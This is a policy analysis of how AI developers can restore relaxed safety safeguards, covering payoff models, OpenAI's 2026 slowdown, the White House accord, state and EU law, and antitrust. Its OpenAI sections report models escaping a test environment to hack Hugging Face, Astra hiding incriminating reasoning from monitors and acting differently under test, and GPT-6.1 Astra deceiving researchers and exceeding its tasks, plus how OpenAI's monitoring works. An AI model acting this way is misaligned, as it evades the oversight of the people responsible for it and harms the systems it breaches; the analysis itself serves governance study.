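To see how cost matters, suppose five equally large developers each decide whether to keep a safeguard. A developer that relaxes it gets 0. One that keeps it gets 2 for each other developer that does the same, minus the safeguard's cost. The 2 could represent business the developer no longer loses to a less careful competitor.

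| Other developers keeping the safeguard | Payoff from keeping it at cost 3 | At cost 7 | At cost 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | −3 |
| 2 | 1 | −3 | −5 |
| 1 | −1 | −5 | −7 |
| 0 | −3 | −7 | −9 |

When the safeguard's cost is 3, a developer does better to keep it as long as at least two others do. If two developers relax, the remaining three still get 1 each by keeping it. If a third relaxes, the last two would get −1 each by keeping it, so they relax as well. A company that then restored the safeguard alone would get −3. Three developers would have to restore it together, after which the other two would gain by joining them.

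At cost 7, the safeguard is worthwhile only if all five developers have it. If one relaxes it, the other four are left with −1 each and the standard collapses. All five then have to restore it together. The unilateralist's curse is therefore much more serious for high-cost safeguards. If each developer has a 10 percent chance of relaxing the safeguard by mistake, the standard has a 41 percent chance of collapsing at cost 7. At cost 3, at least three developers would have to make that mistake, which has about a 0.9 percent chance of happening.

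When the safeguard costs 9, a developer that keeps it gets −1 even if all four rivals keep it too. No group of developers will keep it without enforcement, and they wouldn't want to form such a group, since all five are better off without the safeguard. The public might still want it, because these payoffs don't include the people a model could harm.

A developer may lose more by restoring a safeguard than it would have lost by keeping it. It may have disbanded the team that ran the checks, and its customers have got used to working without them. Suppose keeping the safeguard lowers a developer's payoff by 3, but restoring it lowers the payoff by 5. Three developers can still undo the standard by relaxing the safeguard, but if three restored it together, each would have a net payoff of −1, so restoring the standard takes four.

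If the additional cost of 2 is a one-time expense, three patient developers could still restore the safeguard together. Each would lose 1 in the first year. The other two would then gain by joining them, even at the higher cost of returning, and once all five had covered that cost, each would get 5 a year. This requires each of the first three to be able to absorb a year's loss and to trust the others not to back out before the year ends.

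The example leaves out free riding, in which a developer without a safeguard benefits from other companies' safeguards. Suppose a developer without the safeguard got 1 for each rival that had it, while a developer with the safeguard still got 2 for each such rival, minus 3 in total. Three developers that restored it together would get 1 each instead of 0, but each could get 2 by dropping it while the other two kept it. Each developer would clearly lose by dropping it only if all five had it, getting 4 instead of 5. If a developer without the safeguard also got 2 for each rival that had it, dropping it would always be better, and the example would become a prisoner's dilemma.

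The example also treats the five developers as equal and assumes that they can see one another's choices. A company with half the market can do far more to restore a standard than one with 2 percent, and developers often can't tell what safeguards their rivals have. Adding a sixth developer would also make restraint easier in this example. At cost 9, six developers that all kept the safeguard would get 1 each. In the race model, by contrast, more teams usually mean more danger, which seems closer to how an industry with a careless newcomer would behave.

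### Which safeguards one company can put back

A company's chances depend heavily on which safeguard it has lost.

| Safeguard | How soon one company can restore it | What it achieves while rivals remain looser |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on a product | Days or weeks | Protects the company's own users from accidents, and blocks attackers who can't easily switch |
| Testing time | From the next model onwards | Finds faults in the company's own models, but delays them |
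| A commitment to pause | A day to write, much longer to make believable | Slows only the company that made it |
| Withholding a model's weights | Never, for weights already published | Keeps the next model from becoming freely available |

Filters are the easiest safeguard to restore. The company controls its own servers and can adjust a filter the next week if it blocks too many legitimate requests. The company also gets some benefit whatever its rivals do, because the filter still protects its users from accidents.

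Longer testing also benefits a company regardless of what its rivals do, because it can reveal a serious fault before customers find it. But the company can't delay a model it has already sold. It can retest the model and withdraw it if necessary, which is likely to cost more than waiting would have. Each additional week of testing also costs more when rivals are releasing models quickly.

Anthropic could easily reinstate the commitment to pause that it dropped in February 2026, but rivals would remember why it gave the promise up and might reasonably expect it to do so again. The main difficulty in restoring such a promise is lost credibility, which the company could regain only by keeping the promise when doing so required a sacrifice. A company can also pause without having promised anything, as OpenAI partly did in 2026.

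### OpenAI's slowdown in 2026

OpenAI's conduct from July to November 2026 is the best recent evidence of how much restraint a leading developer can sustain on its own. Most of its measures were new rather than restored, but OpenAI faced the same obstacle as a company restoring a safeguard. It had to accept the disadvantages of a safeguard without knowing whether its rivals would do the same.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
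|---|---|
| July | Stops some research work after its models hack Hugging Face |
| 7 August | Pauses work on Astra that doesn't meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Discloses a two-week pause in some training and a hold on its largest run |
| 28 August | Restarts the large run |
| 3 September | Begins releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 September | Confirms that it won't release GPT-6.1 Astra |
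| 17 November | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI didn't name. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume.

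On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. OpenAI paused the Astra work that didn't yet meet its new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

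The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run slightly longer. It announced that hold on 18 August without giving an end date, and restarted the run ten days later. The first customers got GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after OpenAI warned about the model.

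OpenAI made a more lasting change to its monitoring. Before the summer it had focused on monitoring the work it considered riskiest, which left out some training runs in which a model could use tools. It now required monitoring for all such training and testing of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated detectors look for signs of trouble in a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems, which examine what the model did and how it reasoned. If these systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

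OpenAI estimated that this monitoring took about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. If a laboratory had a fixed amount of computing power for both and no other constraint, it would get through about 17 percent less monitored work, the equivalent of losing two months a year. That is four times as long as the widely reported pause. The actual loss is probably smaller, because laboratories also use a lot of computing power for things that don't need this monitoring. Even so, a company's willingness to keep monitoring despite the lost work is better evidence of lasting restraint than a two-week pause.

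It is unclear how much protection the monitoring provides. In OpenAI's tests, Astra never tried to break into the security systems around an assigned task, while GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried in 56 percent of cases. But OpenAI also found that Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models and could alter its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. Transformer criticised the release for this reason, and warned that Astra often seemed to detect when researchers were testing it and might have behaved well only for the tests. A company can therefore spend more on a safeguard and still have less protection than it had with a weaker model.

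OpenAI gave up a whole product when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests, it disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

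OpenAI released a successor 50 days later. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came with stricter safeguards against hacking, which OpenAI said might interfere with some legitimate security research. OpenAI also cut the price for developers. It is encouraging that OpenAI tightened at least one safeguard while competing on price, because commercial pressure could have led it to loosen that safeguard instead.

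### What rivals did meanwhile

No other large developer is known to have paused its training when OpenAI did in August. On 14 August, four days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic argued that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described this as a reversal of the two companies' usual roles, although Anthropic insisted that its commitment to safety hadn't changed. Both companies were releasing some models to selected partners first, and neither was stopping development altogether.

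Anthropic may have been right that it didn't need to pause. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to other systems during testing, but only after someone had accidentally given them internet access, not by breaking out of a closed environment. If Anthropic's protections were better, it had less to fix, and its decision to continue doesn't show that it was taking advantage of OpenAI's delay.

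Still, OpenAI bore the delay alone. When GPT-6 Astra appeared on 3 September, Anthropic was already selling Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and Willison (2026) noted in *GPT‑6 Astra* that OpenAI had matched their price. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said the same day that OpenAI had fallen behind the pace of model releases by rivals and open-weight developers. Z.ai, which delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks, was the only competitor that visibly delayed a model in August.

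The damage to OpenAI seems to have been small. OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was better than Anthropic's most advanced models. Before the end of September it had also released two smaller GPT-6 models, and Gangwar was describing OpenAI's pace as "breakneck". OpenAI might have gained more customers by releasing Astra in August, so the pause may have done harm that nobody outside the company can see. But a leading developer was evidently able to stop some of its work for a few weeks without losing its place, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest claims about how little room competition leaves developers to slow down.

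Some signs suggest that stricter practices also spread. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave Astra to businesses first so they could fix vulnerabilities, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos. Anthropic's pause in November may also have been imitation, but it came more than three months after OpenAI's, so the timing is poor evidence of that.

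### How much OpenAI's own scare explains

OpenAI attributed the August measures to the Hugging Face incident and to evidence that Astra might be Critical. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the incident but acknowledged that the incident had made them more urgent. OpenAI later said that the two-week pause followed the incident and was meant to harden its training systems, which suggests a closer connection.

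The Astra measures also followed the rule for Critical models in OpenAI's framework, which applies even to models the company has no plans to release. The rule predated the incident, and it led OpenAI to act when its tests couldn't rule out the Critical level. This is useful evidence that a framework can restrain the company that wrote it, although OpenAI kept the restraint brief and alone decided when it had done enough.

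OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 is the best evidence that a company can hold back without a public disaster forcing it to. OpenAI made the decision more than two months after the Hugging Face incident, based on its own test results. But it was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it could cancel an upgrade without leaving customers with an old product. OpenAI might have decided differently on the same results if a rival had just overtaken it. The July incident may also have influenced the decision, because releasing a model known to exceed its instructions would have been very hard to defend after a previous one had hacked five companies' systems.

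OpenAI could presumably have monitored more of its training before July at a similar proportional cost, but it expanded the monitoring only after the scare. It may have needed time to build the system, and it had less reason to hurry when its models were weaker. Even so, the simplest explanation is that the scare made a known expense seem worth paying.

A developer that dropped a safeguard to keep up with a rival may never get a scare like the one that led OpenAI to slow down. Its customers might see nothing wrong, and the harm it contributed to could be spread across several companies' models or never come to light. OpenAI's slowdown shows that one company can hold back for a while just after being frightened by its own models. The slowdown is much weaker evidence that a company would restore a safeguard after a year in which dropping it seemed to do no harm.

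### Private reasons to go first

A company may have its own reasons to restore a safeguard even if rivals don't follow, and these can be enough to start a wider restoration. In the five-developer example at cost 3, suppose one company also gets a private benefit of 4 from having the safeguard, perhaps because its customers are banks. It can restore the safeguard alone and come out 1 ahead. A second company with a private benefit of 2 would have lost by going first, but gains 1 by going second. The third needs no private benefit, because two others already have the safeguard, and the last two then gain by joining. The first company's move has then led all five to restore the safeguard without any agreement. At cost 7, the same company would lose 3 by going first, so the restoration would not start.

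Liability gives a company one reason to restore a safeguard alone, because doing so reduces the legal exposure that removing it added. The benefit is hard to estimate because courts have decided few cases of this kind, and a company may give less weight to a lawsuit that could be years away.

Customers have reasons to want both stronger and weaker safeguards. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files has reason to want the agent to stay within its instructions, and might pay more for one that does. But safeguards also interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's would sometimes slow or stop tasks unrelated to hacking. It expected more of these interruptions at launch than it ultimately wanted, and planned to adjust the safeguards later. Those adjustments could make the safeguards more accurate or simply weaker, and outsiders may find it difficult to tell which.

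Staff can have a more immediate influence because they can leave. OpenAI had recently lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and other senior safety staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. The threat of leaving gives employees some power to bring a safeguard back, as long as the company needs them and they have somewhere better to go. If every laboratory has relaxed the same safeguard, threatening to join a competitor won't achieve much.

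Regulators and investors can also make restraint worthwhile. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, reported that US lawmakers were stepping up work in August on an "AI Kill Switch" bill after incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A company that tightens its own safeguards may hope to avoid a stricter law. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and another serious incident could have lowered the value of those shares. But investors would presumably have worried about a long delay too.

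These incentives are strongest just after something has gone wrong. Journalists, lawmakers and employees pay close attention for a few weeks, then pay less. The competitive disadvantage of keeping a safeguard stays the same or grows as rivals release better models. Freedman expected the duration of the efforts to depend partly on market pressure and partly on how hard it was for companies to check whether their models were behaving as intended. A company is therefore most likely to keep a restored safeguard if the disadvantage soon becomes small, or if rivals adopt the safeguard while the company's own incentives are still strong.

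OpenAI does not appear to think its own restraint is enough. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that the industry should start building tools to coordinate the pace of development across laboratories and countries. OpenAI has since promised to work on voluntary standards with other developers "with or without government support", and to seek international agreement on when development should slow or stop.

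## Agreements and laws that could restore a common standard

A developer that wants its rivals to join it in restoring a safeguard can promise to match them, sign an agreement with them, or support a law that binds everyone. The table lists these options from weakest to strongest.

| Device | Whom it binds | What it demands | Who checks | Open-weight and foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
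| Matching promise, such as Anthropic's | The company that makes it | A level of safety that depends on what rivals do | Mostly the company itself | Their conduct can trigger the promise, but it doesn't bind them |
| White House accord | Six American companies | Controls and audits, with no stated level | Company staff, a hired auditor and a board committee | No foreign developer has signed |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Large developers | Mainly disclosure | State officials | Both, if they are large enough |
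| EU AI Act | Developers that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU | A level of safety, in general terms | The European Commission | Both, though nobody can recall downloaded weights |

### Promises to match rivals

Appendix A of Anthropic's policy obliges the company to match stricter rivals only when it has strong evidence about them, which it admits it will often lack. Without that evidence, a matching promise can fail even when every company is willing to keep it. Suppose two companies, Cedar and Elm, have each promised to keep a filter as long as there is strong evidence that the other has one. Both have filters, but neither can see the other's, so neither promise applies and either company could drop its filter without breaking its word.

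A company's own announcement that it has a safeguard is weak evidence. Suppose Cedar thinks there is a 70 percent chance that Elm has a proper safeguard, and Elm then announces that it does. If 95 percent of companies with the safeguard would say so, but so would 60 percent of companies without it, Cedar should now be only about 79 percent sure. Confirmation from an outside examiner with access to Elm's systems would be more convincing. If such examiners confirmed 95 percent of real safeguards and wrongly reported one at only 5 percent of companies without it, a confirmation should raise Cedar's confidence from 70 percent to about 98 percent.

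Examiners' reports give a company more confidence about its rivals than announcements do, and the difference grows with the number of rivals. This matters because one of Anthropic's commitments applies only if all competitors with highly capable models can make strong safety arguments. If there were four such competitors and a company judged each independently, it could be 38 percent sure about all four based on announcements and 91 percent sure based on examiners' reports.

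Two developers gave outside evaluators access in the autumn of 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access much like that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in mid-November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

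These assessors could supply part of what a matching promise needs. METR works inside both companies, so it could judge them by the same standard and tell each whether the other's protections are at least as strong, without revealing how those protections work. Both companies would have to agree, because the current arrangements concern each company's own systems. The arrangements also cover only two developers, while Anthropic needs to know about every competitor that is close to building a highly capable model. Both companies invited their assessors voluntarily, so a rival can't count on the access lasting.

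Anthropic also provides for outside review of its Risk Reports, and requires it when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Reviewers can have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they shouldn't be organisations that depend entirely on companies like Anthropic for income. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. About once a year, a third party also reviews whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were safe. Rivals can learn about Anthropic through these measures, but they would have to accept similar scrutiny for Anthropic to learn about them.

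Promises to match rivals' safeguards wouldn't by themselves bring back a filter that every developer has dropped, even with perfect information, because no rival would have a filter to match. One developer has to restore it first, or enough of them have to do so together to make restraint worthwhile.

### The White House accord

Six companies took a step together on 29 September 2026, when the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk, for xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. (The administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for all AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that the accord asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

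- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including its ability to help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical threats;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

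The companies also promised to keep their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed such incidents.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was the main author of the Trump AI accord. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, the idea came out of Zuckerberg's conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, and Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed. The accord contained no penalties or timetable.

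The timetable came on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The last commitment is softer, since each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the same January date to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

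The companies must hire the auditors by a certain date, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A board committee could therefore hold its first review at the end of January with only the company's own account to consider.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the companies face no legal consequence for ignoring it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he also proposed a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort. Amodei was more reserved than Trump that day, saying that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

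A larger weakness is that the accord sets no common level of safety. The minimum standards due in January are internal, and each company writes its own. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

An audit can't make up for a weak standard. Suppose one company aims to block 60 percent of dangerous requests and does, while another aims for 98 percent and blocks 95. An auditor asked whether the controls work as intended would pass the first company and fail the second, although the second protects the public far better. A company that expected such an audit might lower its target to be sure of meeting it.

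The accord is still useful because it gives six competitors the same tasks and dates, so none of them has to set up an audit alone, and each can see whether the others have hired an auditor. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Those meetings could produce a common standard if the companies are willing to write one down.

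The text also leaves room for a law, stating that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps". Public opinion might support such a law. In a September poll reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55 percent said it would be good to slow AI development.

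### OpenAI's call for industry standards

Three weeks before the accord, OpenAI promised to work on voluntary industry standards. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), written by OpenAI's head of global affairs, proposed starting with monitoring. Developers would have to watch for models that pursue an objective in ways that violate human intent, and show that their safeguards against such behaviour are effective. If a model broke through another organisation's security during development and reached its protected systems or data, the developer would have to notify that organisation promptly in writing.

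Monitoring is a sensible place for a common standard to start. A company benefits from knowing what its own models are doing even if its rivals don't monitor theirs. But monitoring uses a lot of computing power, so a company that adopts it alone falls behind a little. A common rule would remove most of that disadvantage, and outside assessors can test a company's monitoring by trying to evade it.

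OpenAI wants such standards to complement mandatory ones. Lehane called for a federal law with common testing, independent assessment and incident reporting, and described current practice as a "fragmented system of private governance" in which laboratories largely set their own rules. Until Congress acts, OpenAI supports state laws, hoping they will add up to a national baseline. In September it endorsed two California bills that had passed the legislature. SB 813 would create a process for designating organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set rules for the registration and independence of AI auditors. Rules like these would make an audit under the White House accord more informative, because a company could otherwise choose a lenient auditor.

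### What California and New York require

Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

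The law allows a developer to weaken its framework, but within 30 days of making a material change, the developer must publish the new version with a justification. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, in which the company explains how it meets its legal duties, adopts the same deadline. The justification doesn't have to satisfy anyone, so a company could write that it had dropped its filter because a rival had none. If that was true and the company followed its revised framework, it would have met this requirement.

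New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have set a level of safety, though a vague one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition of amendments that relied on disclosure instead and brought it close to California's law. Like that law, it appears to let a developer weaken its framework if the developer publishes and justifies the change. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the main duties begin in January 2027.

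These laws make a reset easier to see. A company with a purely voluntary policy can loosen a safeguard quietly, without explaining why. SB 53 requires it to publish the change and the reason, so a researcher applying the tests for a reset would at least have a dated document and a stated motive. A false or misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk can also be a violation. However, rivals could cite the published change as a reason to make the same one.

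The penalties are unlikely to determine whether a leading company complies. A $1 million penalty is 0.005 percent of yearly revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion. The publicity and the risk of private lawsuits probably matter more.

### Whether a competitor clause makes a later weakening lawful

SB 53 requires a company to comply with its own framework, so a competitor clause could matter a lot. Suppose Cedar's framework promises a filter against biological misuse, and Cedar wants to drop it because its competitor Elm has none.

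| Cedar's published framework | What Cedar does | Likely position under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Promises the filter, with no exception | Drops the filter and leaves the text alone | Violation, because Cedar isn't following its framework |
| Promises the filter, with no exception | Changes the text, explains why within 30 days, then drops the filter | Lawful |
| Promises the filter unless a rival has none | Drops the filter under the exception | Lawful, if Cedar meets the exception's conditions |

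Cedar could lawfully lower its safeguards without the clause by amending its framework, but the clause changes how much the public learns. In the last row, Cedar hasn't modified its framework, so it can argue that it doesn't have to justify a modification. Any public notice then depends on the clause itself. If the clause requires Cedar to acknowledge the change, the public would still get some notice, and the state could presumably enforce that requirement as part of the framework. Without that requirement, Cedar could lower its safeguards with less explanation than if its framework had never mentioned competitors.

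OpenAI's position is more complicated because its competitor clause is in its Preparedness Framework but not in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it designates as its framework under California law. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, if the remaining risk from a model exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI won't deploy the model without further protections. Read alone, that framework doesn't permit OpenAI to accept more risk in response to a rival's carelessness.

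The two documents also define harm differently. The competitor clause covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths, whereas the Frontier Governance Framework counts a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If OpenAI weakened a filter after a rival's release and this made an attack that would kill 200 people more likely, that might not count as severe harm under the clause, but it would under the framework. OpenAI could therefore comply with its voluntary policy and still violate the document that the state can enforce.

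There are ways around this. OpenAI decides for itself which risks are acceptable, and its legal framework lists market analyses and insights from other deployed models among the sources for its assessments, so it could compare itself with rivals without relying on any clause. The legal framework also states that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", which might support an argument that the clause is part of what OpenAI told the state. But OpenAI presents the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law, so using it to justify doing less would be awkward. A court would have to settle the question, and none appears to have done so.

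Anthropic addresses California's SB 53 in compliance documents separate from its voluntary commitments, so its promises to match safer rivals may not be enforceable under that law. If Anthropic moved those promises into the compliance document, California could enforce them, and competitors would have more reason to believe them. Anthropic could still amend them, but it would have to publish and justify the changes.

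### What the EU can enforce

The EU's AI Act goes further than the state laws because it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever their own frameworks say. Developers can show that they comply by following the code of practice. According to an August 2026 report in The Next Web, the European Commission has been able since August 2 to evaluate these models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

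A competitor clause is a weak defence in Europe. A company that lowers a safeguard under its own policy must still show that the risk from its model is acceptable, and the Commission can disagree. Signatories of the code must also give the EU's AI Office access to an updated framework within five business days, compared with California's 30. The code leaves some room for a developer to argue that its criteria for acceptable risk include a comparison with rivals. But the European regulator can test the model and order changes, whereas in California the developer mainly has to publish its reasoning.

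The Commission's power depends on how it interprets "acceptable". If it judged each model against the rest of the market, its standard would fall along with the industry's. To restore the earlier standard, a regulator would have to hold companies to a level that most of them no longer met, while they warned that customers would lose access to the best models.

The Act applies to foreign developers that place their models on the EU market. It exempts many open-source models from some paperwork, but not those with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable and potentially most harmful models. A developer that publishes such a model's weights therefore has the same duty to reduce risk as one that sells access. Enforcement is harder after the weights are released, because an order to withdraw the model doesn't remove downloaded copies, so the threat of penalties has to deter the developer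 before release. A developer with no European business might also ignore a fine.

### Antitrust law

US antitrust law makes it harder for developers to restore a standard by agreement. It prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain competition, and an agreement to release products more slowly looks a lot like that. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers treat public support for slowing AI development by the companies' leaders as evidence of an illegal agreement.

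The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies agreed. Several chief executives can call for caution in public without having arranged it, since each may believe caution is needed. But the suit exposes a problem for coordination. If Cedar needs to be confident that Elm will restore its filter too, the easiest way is for the two companies to talk and exchange promises, which is also the evidence a plaintiff would look for.

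Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. They may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Companies can share a method for detecting deceptive models without affecting anyone's prices or release dates, so a waiver adds little there. It could be essential for a joint decision to hold back a class of models for six months, which carries much more antitrust risk because customers would go without a product that competition might have given them.

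Lawyers seem to think that AI developers can already cooperate a fair amount on safety under antitrust law. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by Miller of the law firm V&E, says that laboratories can do more together than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests, and that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), and most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

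Enforcement agencies can easily withdraw or narrow guidance if companies abuse it. Legislators might find an exemption hard to repeal, and it could protect firms that used safety as a pretext for keeping prices up or delaying a cheap product. But guidance mostly covers what the agencies themselves will do. It doesn't stop customers from suing, as they did in the September case, so it would reassure a company worried about private suits less than a statute would.

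Developers can lower the risk by not dealing with each other directly. An assessor working inside several companies could publish whether each one meets a standard, so rivals could get assurance without discussing their plans. A standards body could write the requirement, and each company could decide separately whether to adopt it. A law requiring the safeguard would be safest, because a company that follows a legal duty doesn't need its competitors' agreement. This is a reason to prefer law for the costliest safeguards, such as delaying a release, and to leave testing methods and monitoring to industry standards.

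### Developers outside the agreement

None of these measures covers every developer. The White House accord leaves out Microsoft. It also leaves out Amazon, the developer of the strongest American open-weight model, and every Chinese developer, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. SB 53 places its main duties on large developers, so a smaller company could publish a dangerous model under much lighter obligations.

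How much an agreement can achieve without every developer depends on the safeguard. Suppose the parties serve 90 percent of all users, and the safeguard prevents half of the accidents among those users. If accidents are otherwise spread evenly, the agreement prevents 45 percent of all accidents even if nobody else joins. The same agreement might prevent almost no attacks by people who can switch to an unprotected model. An agreement among the largest companies is therefore well suited to monitoring, testing and protection against accidents. It does less against misuse, where it mainly gives defenders months to prepare before an outsider's model catches up.

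Lehane accepts that models from around the world, including open ones, will increasingly approach today's frontier. Yet he wants federal safety rules to apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems, and doesn't want those rules to become an indirect policy on open weights. These aims are compatible only if the law defines the most capable systems by what they can do. A law that covered whichever laboratories were ahead at the time would share the weakness of Tse and colleagues' tiers, and would stop covering dangerous open models as the frontier advanced. A fixed capability threshold would keep those models covered, but the law would eventually apply to more than a handful of developers.

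American states can't do much about a model that a foreign company publishes abroad. The EU can keep the company out of a large market, but that is a much weaker threat to a developer that gives its model away than to one that sells services there. Anthropic urges countries that regulate AI to harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom among themselves. A government can change its standards in response to another government's for much the same reasons that a company responds to a rival's.

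### Whether common rules entrench large firms

Common rules can also protect the companies that already lead. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and testing. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, warned that such rules would push costs onto "smaller upstarts" and could shield established firms from competition, but added that the protections might still be needed (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

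OpenAI made this objection itself in 2025, when it told California's governor that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". By August 2026 it was describing its own new safeguards as a source of "great cost and delays". A company that has already paid for a safeguard gains an advantage when the law makes everyone else pay for it too, even if that was not its reason for supporting the law.

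Much of the cost of compliance is roughly the same for any developer, so it takes up a larger share of a small developer's revenue. Suppose a set of rules costs $20 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, 4 percent for one that earns $500 million, and 40 percent for one that earns $50 million. A revenue threshold like California's exempts the last company, and a start-up years from the frontier would have little to fear from a law with such a threshold.

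The difficult case is a small company with a very capable model. Exempting it would let one careless release lower the standard for everyone, but including it might drive it out of business or push it to join a larger firm. Governments could ease this conflict by paying for some of the testing or by letting small developers use a public testing body. They could also tie the strictest duties to dangerous capabilities, so that a start-up would pay nothing for a harmless product but a great deal for a model that can break into banks. Some firms would still be unable to afford to build such a model, and competition would suffer. But it would be hard to keep any common standard if dangerous models were exempt because their makers were small.

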